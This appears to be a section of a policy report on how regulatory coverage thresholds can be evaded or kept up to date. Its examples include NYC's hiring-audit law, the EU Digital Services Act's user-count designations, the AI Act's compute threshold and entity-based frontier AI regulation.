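| Statements from those who claim to be exempt | Unchecked self-classification | Untried for hiring software; in use for some investment advisers |
| Central public register of audits | Null compliance | Proposal for hiring audits; in use for federal grants |
| Duties on vendors | Unchecked self-classification | Proposal; the Council dropped it from the hiring law |
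| Published user numbers | Null compliance | In use, and upheld twice in court |
| Duty to notify, with a right to rebut | Unchecked self-classification and overbreadth | In force in the EU; little evidence yet |
| Power to designate below the line | Avoidance and drift | In force in the EU; little evidence yet |
| Scheduled reviews | Drift | In force in California; first recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |
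| Rules against splitting | Avoidance | Long use in banking, with evidence of harm to honest businesses |
| Coverage by company | Drift | Proposal; California and New York use part of the idea |

### Registers and statements of exemption

Gerchick and colleagues, who struggled to find audits under Local Law 144, have proposed a central register. Employers would register a compliant audit with the regulator before using a tool, and the regulator would publish every audit on one page. The register would also keep old audits, because some employers had erased an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to drop it from their data. They model the register on the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, which collects audits from organisations that spend large federal grants.

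*Auditing Work* and *Null Compliance* also recommend a central collection. It would save researchers hundreds of hours and help applicants compare employers. But it would not end null compliance, because an employer that considers itself exempt would still file nothing.

A statement of exemption would fill that gap. An employer that uses scoring software but has no audit would file a short form naming the tool, describing how recruiters use the score, and explaining why it thinks the law does not apply. American securities law already exempts advisers to venture capital funds and some smaller private funds from full registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but requires them to file a shorter public form that identifies their exemption.

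These statements would also give DCWP a list to sample from. If it checked 100 at random and found 20 wrong, it could estimate that between 12 and 28 percent of all claimed exemptions were wrong, which nobody can calculate today.

The experience of public agencies suggests that the form must require reasons. Outsiders learned almost nothing from the unexplained "no" answers in California's first inventory, but they could challenge some of the reasons agencies gave in the second. The main drawback is paperwork for employers that really are exempt. The city could reduce it by not requiring the form from employers that use no scoring software, though some that do use it would then stay silent and claim they don't.

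*Null Compliance* favors removing most of the employer's choice about whether the law applies by covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result and however the vendor built it. Both of the Manhattan companies that buy the same résumé program would then need an audit. The paper acknowledges that the present rule has the advantage that it may encourage employers to rely less on these tools. This is an advantage only if employers change what recruiters do, not just the weights they write down.

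### Duties on vendors

*Auditing Work* recommends that future laws place audit duties on vendors or hiring platforms as well as employers. A vendor with its own legal duty would have less reason to withhold data from auditors. One interviewee proposed making vendors publish the audits of all the employers that use their tools. That would also help enforcement, because the regulator could use a vendor's customer list to find employers that had the tool but no audit.

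Some audits already describe the vendor's product more than the employer's hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted reports with identical results, which they call "silent duplicates". JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all published audits of HireVue tools that seemed to draw on the same analyses. If several employers are posting the same calculation, the vendor could publish it once, at lower cost.

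A vendor's audit cannot show what happens when one employer interviews only the top ten scorers, so employers would still have to report their own cut-offs and results. A city also has limited jurisdiction over vendors, though this is less of an obstacle for a state or Congress. The evidence for vendor duties is indirect. Five of the first 19 audits that researchers found came from vendors, which had no duty to publish anything. Vendors can therefore produce audits, but the ones that volunteer may be those with good results.

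### Published user numbers

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content, places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms and search engines must publish their user numbers every six months, and the European Commission designates those that reach the threshold. A designated service must assess and reduce the risks it creates, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

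The European Commission announced its latest three designations on August 31, 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. All three were based on user numbers the services had declared themselves. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, gives 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox. Roblox declared a number only 3.6 percent above the threshold, although a slightly lower one would have spared it the extra duties. Platforms promote their size to investors and advertisers, so understating it would be awkward. AI developers have no such reason to publish their training compute.

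#### Who counts as a user?

The fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation, and the case depended on how to count its users. Zalando's website sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only hosting the other sellers makes it an online platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted, a figure it based on the value of the other sellers' sales.

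In September 2025, the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's designation of Zalando as a very large online platform. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025) explains, Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million visitors had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission could count all of them. Some products had a single page whoever was selling them, and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. Zalando would have reached the 45 million threshold if 54 percent of its visitors had seen another seller's offer (45 ÷ 83), so the result depended on who had to prove the number.

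This approach gives companies a good reason to keep records, because a company that cannot separate its users has to count them all. It may also cover a service whose true user count is below the threshold. Zalando complained to Euronews (2025) that there was no common method for counting users and that the law therefore applied unevenly. It appealed that November, and one of its six grounds is that the court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

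#### Can a large platform claim to be harmless?

Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that its shop posed no systemic risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*. The General Court rejected the challenge in November 2025. Reuters' *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025) reports that the judges accepted the EU's decision to include marketplaces with more than 45 million users. BEUC (2025), a consumer organisation which intervened on the Commission's side, said the court considered any interference with Amazon's fundamental rights justified. Amazon told AFP that it intended to appeal (*EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025).

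The court thus accepted size as a proxy for risk, much as the American aviation authority used age as a proxy for fitness to fly. The ruling is encouraging for anyone who wants to defend a simple numerical threshold, but the threshold did not prevent lawsuits. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* notes that the owners of Stripchat and Pornhub also challenged their designations. Zalando's first judgment came more than two years after its designation.

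#### Which part of ChatGPT?

A user count also leaves open which parts of a product the law covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the figure of 159.1 million ChatGPT users counts only those who use its search function. Many other people use the chatbot without searching the web. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, apparently without separating its functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the question is unsettled.

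Frontier AI laws could adopt the publishing duty even if they keep a compute threshold. Developers could report each model's compute as a range, such as 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations, which would reveal less about their methods than an exact figure. Outsiders could then see which models were near the threshold, though they would still need an auditor to confirm the numbers.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

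Under the hiring law, an employer that decides it is exempt can stay silent. Silence is riskier for developers under the AI Act, because failing to notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold is a violation, and an investigator does not first have to prove that the model is dangerous.

Allowing providers to argue that a model above the threshold is harmless reduces overbreadth. But their evidence will probably be test results, which can be misleading if the tests fail to draw out the model's full capabilities. If the number of models above the threshold grows as forecast, officials may also have to read many technical arguments, or accept some without much checking.

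The Commission uses criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to decide whether to designate a model below the threshold. These include the model's size, the quality or size of its training data, its performance on tests, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

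Suppose a company distils a large model into a small one that takes 8 × 10^24 operations to train, and 12,000 European businesses sign up to use it. California and New York would not treat the small model as a frontier model. The Commission could designate it based on its test results and reach, without proving that the company made it small to avoid the law. Designation is therefore a good remedy for both avoidance and drift.

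A developer can calculate compute before training, but it cannot know how officials will weigh the seven criteria afterwards. The Act reduces this uncertainty by letting a designated provider ask for a reassessment after six months.

### Scheduled reviews

A review can move the threshold for all models at once, while designation deals with one model at a time. California's SB 53 requires yearly recommendations on its definitions, but only the legislature can act on them. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, contrasts this with Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission amend the Act's thresholds to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

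Europe's method should be faster, which matters when a year of efficiency gains can make a number outdated. California's method gives elected legislators the final decision and makes sudden changes less likely, but a recommendation has no effect if the legislature ignores it. A stronger clause could put the recommended number into force after six months unless legislators voted against it.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition that changes with models' capabilities. Such a definition would have the same problems as other capability triggers.

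### Rules against splitting

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a customer with $18,000 might try to deposit $9,000 twice. Federal law requires banks to add together cash deposits that they know one person made on the same business day, so the two deposits count as $18,000. It also makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, a practice known as structuring.

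The crime depends on motive, which has caused problems for both prosecutors and small businesses. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had used cash to buy cheques for less than $10,000 each at several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. The tax authorities later seized money from small businesses based on their deposit patterns. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money was legal in about 90% of the sampled cases where its source was known. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

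A rule that adds things together is therefore the better model for AI laws, because it works the same way for honest and dishonest parties. Local Law 144 would benefit from one. Suppose a program's résumé score counts for 40 percent of a hiring decision, and a work sample and an interview count for 30 percent each. The employer needs an audit because the score has the largest weight. If the program instead gives separate scores for skills and experience, worth 20 percent each, neither outweighs the interview. A rule that added together all of a program's outputs would bring their combined weight back to 40 percent.

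California's and New York's rules on later training and affiliates' revenue already prevent the simplest kinds of splitting, but they do not deal with distillation.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would base coverage on the developer. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

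One argument for regulating companies rather than models is that companies at the frontier change more slowly than models do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold, but OpenAI would have been easy to identify as a frontier company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks do not come from a single model. A company might let a spy steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might connect a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons to a weaker model that knows about them. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail. A pill, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory.

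Covering companies rather than models also avoids having to define a "new model". A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, whatever it called its releases. Capability triggers give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings a model under the law. Covering companies avoids that incentive.

The proposal still has to define which spending counts. The sample text refers to models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and companies could dispute which models fit that description. A company that spent $1.1 billion could also describe $200 million of it as ordinary product development. But accountants already examine such figures, so a regulator could check them more easily than how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

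#### Small firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan count the exclusion of small firms as an advantage because it protects start-ups and lets regulators concentrate on a few companies. The drawback is that a laboratory spending $300 million might match last year's best model, including any dangers it had. They concede that dangerous abilities could spread widely and that they have no very good answer for risks from models behind the frontier. If that happened, they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier AI for defence.

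#### Spin-offs

A company might divide $1.2 billion of research spending between two subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to handle this. Banking law has tests for common control, labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer, and courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. Because there are so few frontier developers, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious.

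That is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for a real spin-off. If the company sells half of its research division to independent investors, no common owner remains, and both halves could fall outside the law while continuing the same work. A law could keep each half covered for a few years after the sale, but this would burden some companies that really had become small.

#### Open-weight releases

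Company-based coverage is weakest once a developer has published a model's weights. The law can regulate a covered company's decision to release them, but not the many small firms and individuals who may then remove the safeguards, because none of them spends close to $1 billion. A developer below the spending threshold could also publish its own weights without being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider restricting the use or possession of powerful models, but warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination.

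California and New York adopted part of the idea in their revenue tests, but a spending test alone would also cover a rich company whose models all fell below 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a possible intermediate step that combines a model-based trigger with duties on the whole company.

### The case against giving officials more discretion

Several of these remedies let officials decide which companies or models a law covers. Critics object that this makes the law less predictable, gives companies a reason to lobby those officials, and leads to lawsuits.

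A federal agency that stretched a vague definition to cover new models could easily lose in court, and the risk is greater than it was a few years ago. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) discusses two relevant developments. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress would therefore have to state the power to cover new models plainly. State agencies face their own states' rules on deference.

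Regulatory capture is also a reasonable worry. Lawfare describes a proposed self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to federal court. The Trump administration is considering such a body. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that it would write stifling rules. Ordinary agencies can also narrow a definition after businesses object, as California's privacy agency did.

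Fixed rules do not prevent lawsuits or lobbying. Companies sued over the 45 million threshold even though it is just a number, and they can lobby a legislature for a favorable number just as they can lobby an agency for a favorable interpretation. Legislators can limit officials' discretion by listing the criteria, requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing a quick appeal.

How much discretion officials should have over a law's scope also depends on the consequences of being covered. If California let its technology department designate models under SB 53, a developer whose model was designated by mistake would mostly have to publish documents and report incidents. The same power would need much stronger safeguards in a law that allowed officials to block a model's release.
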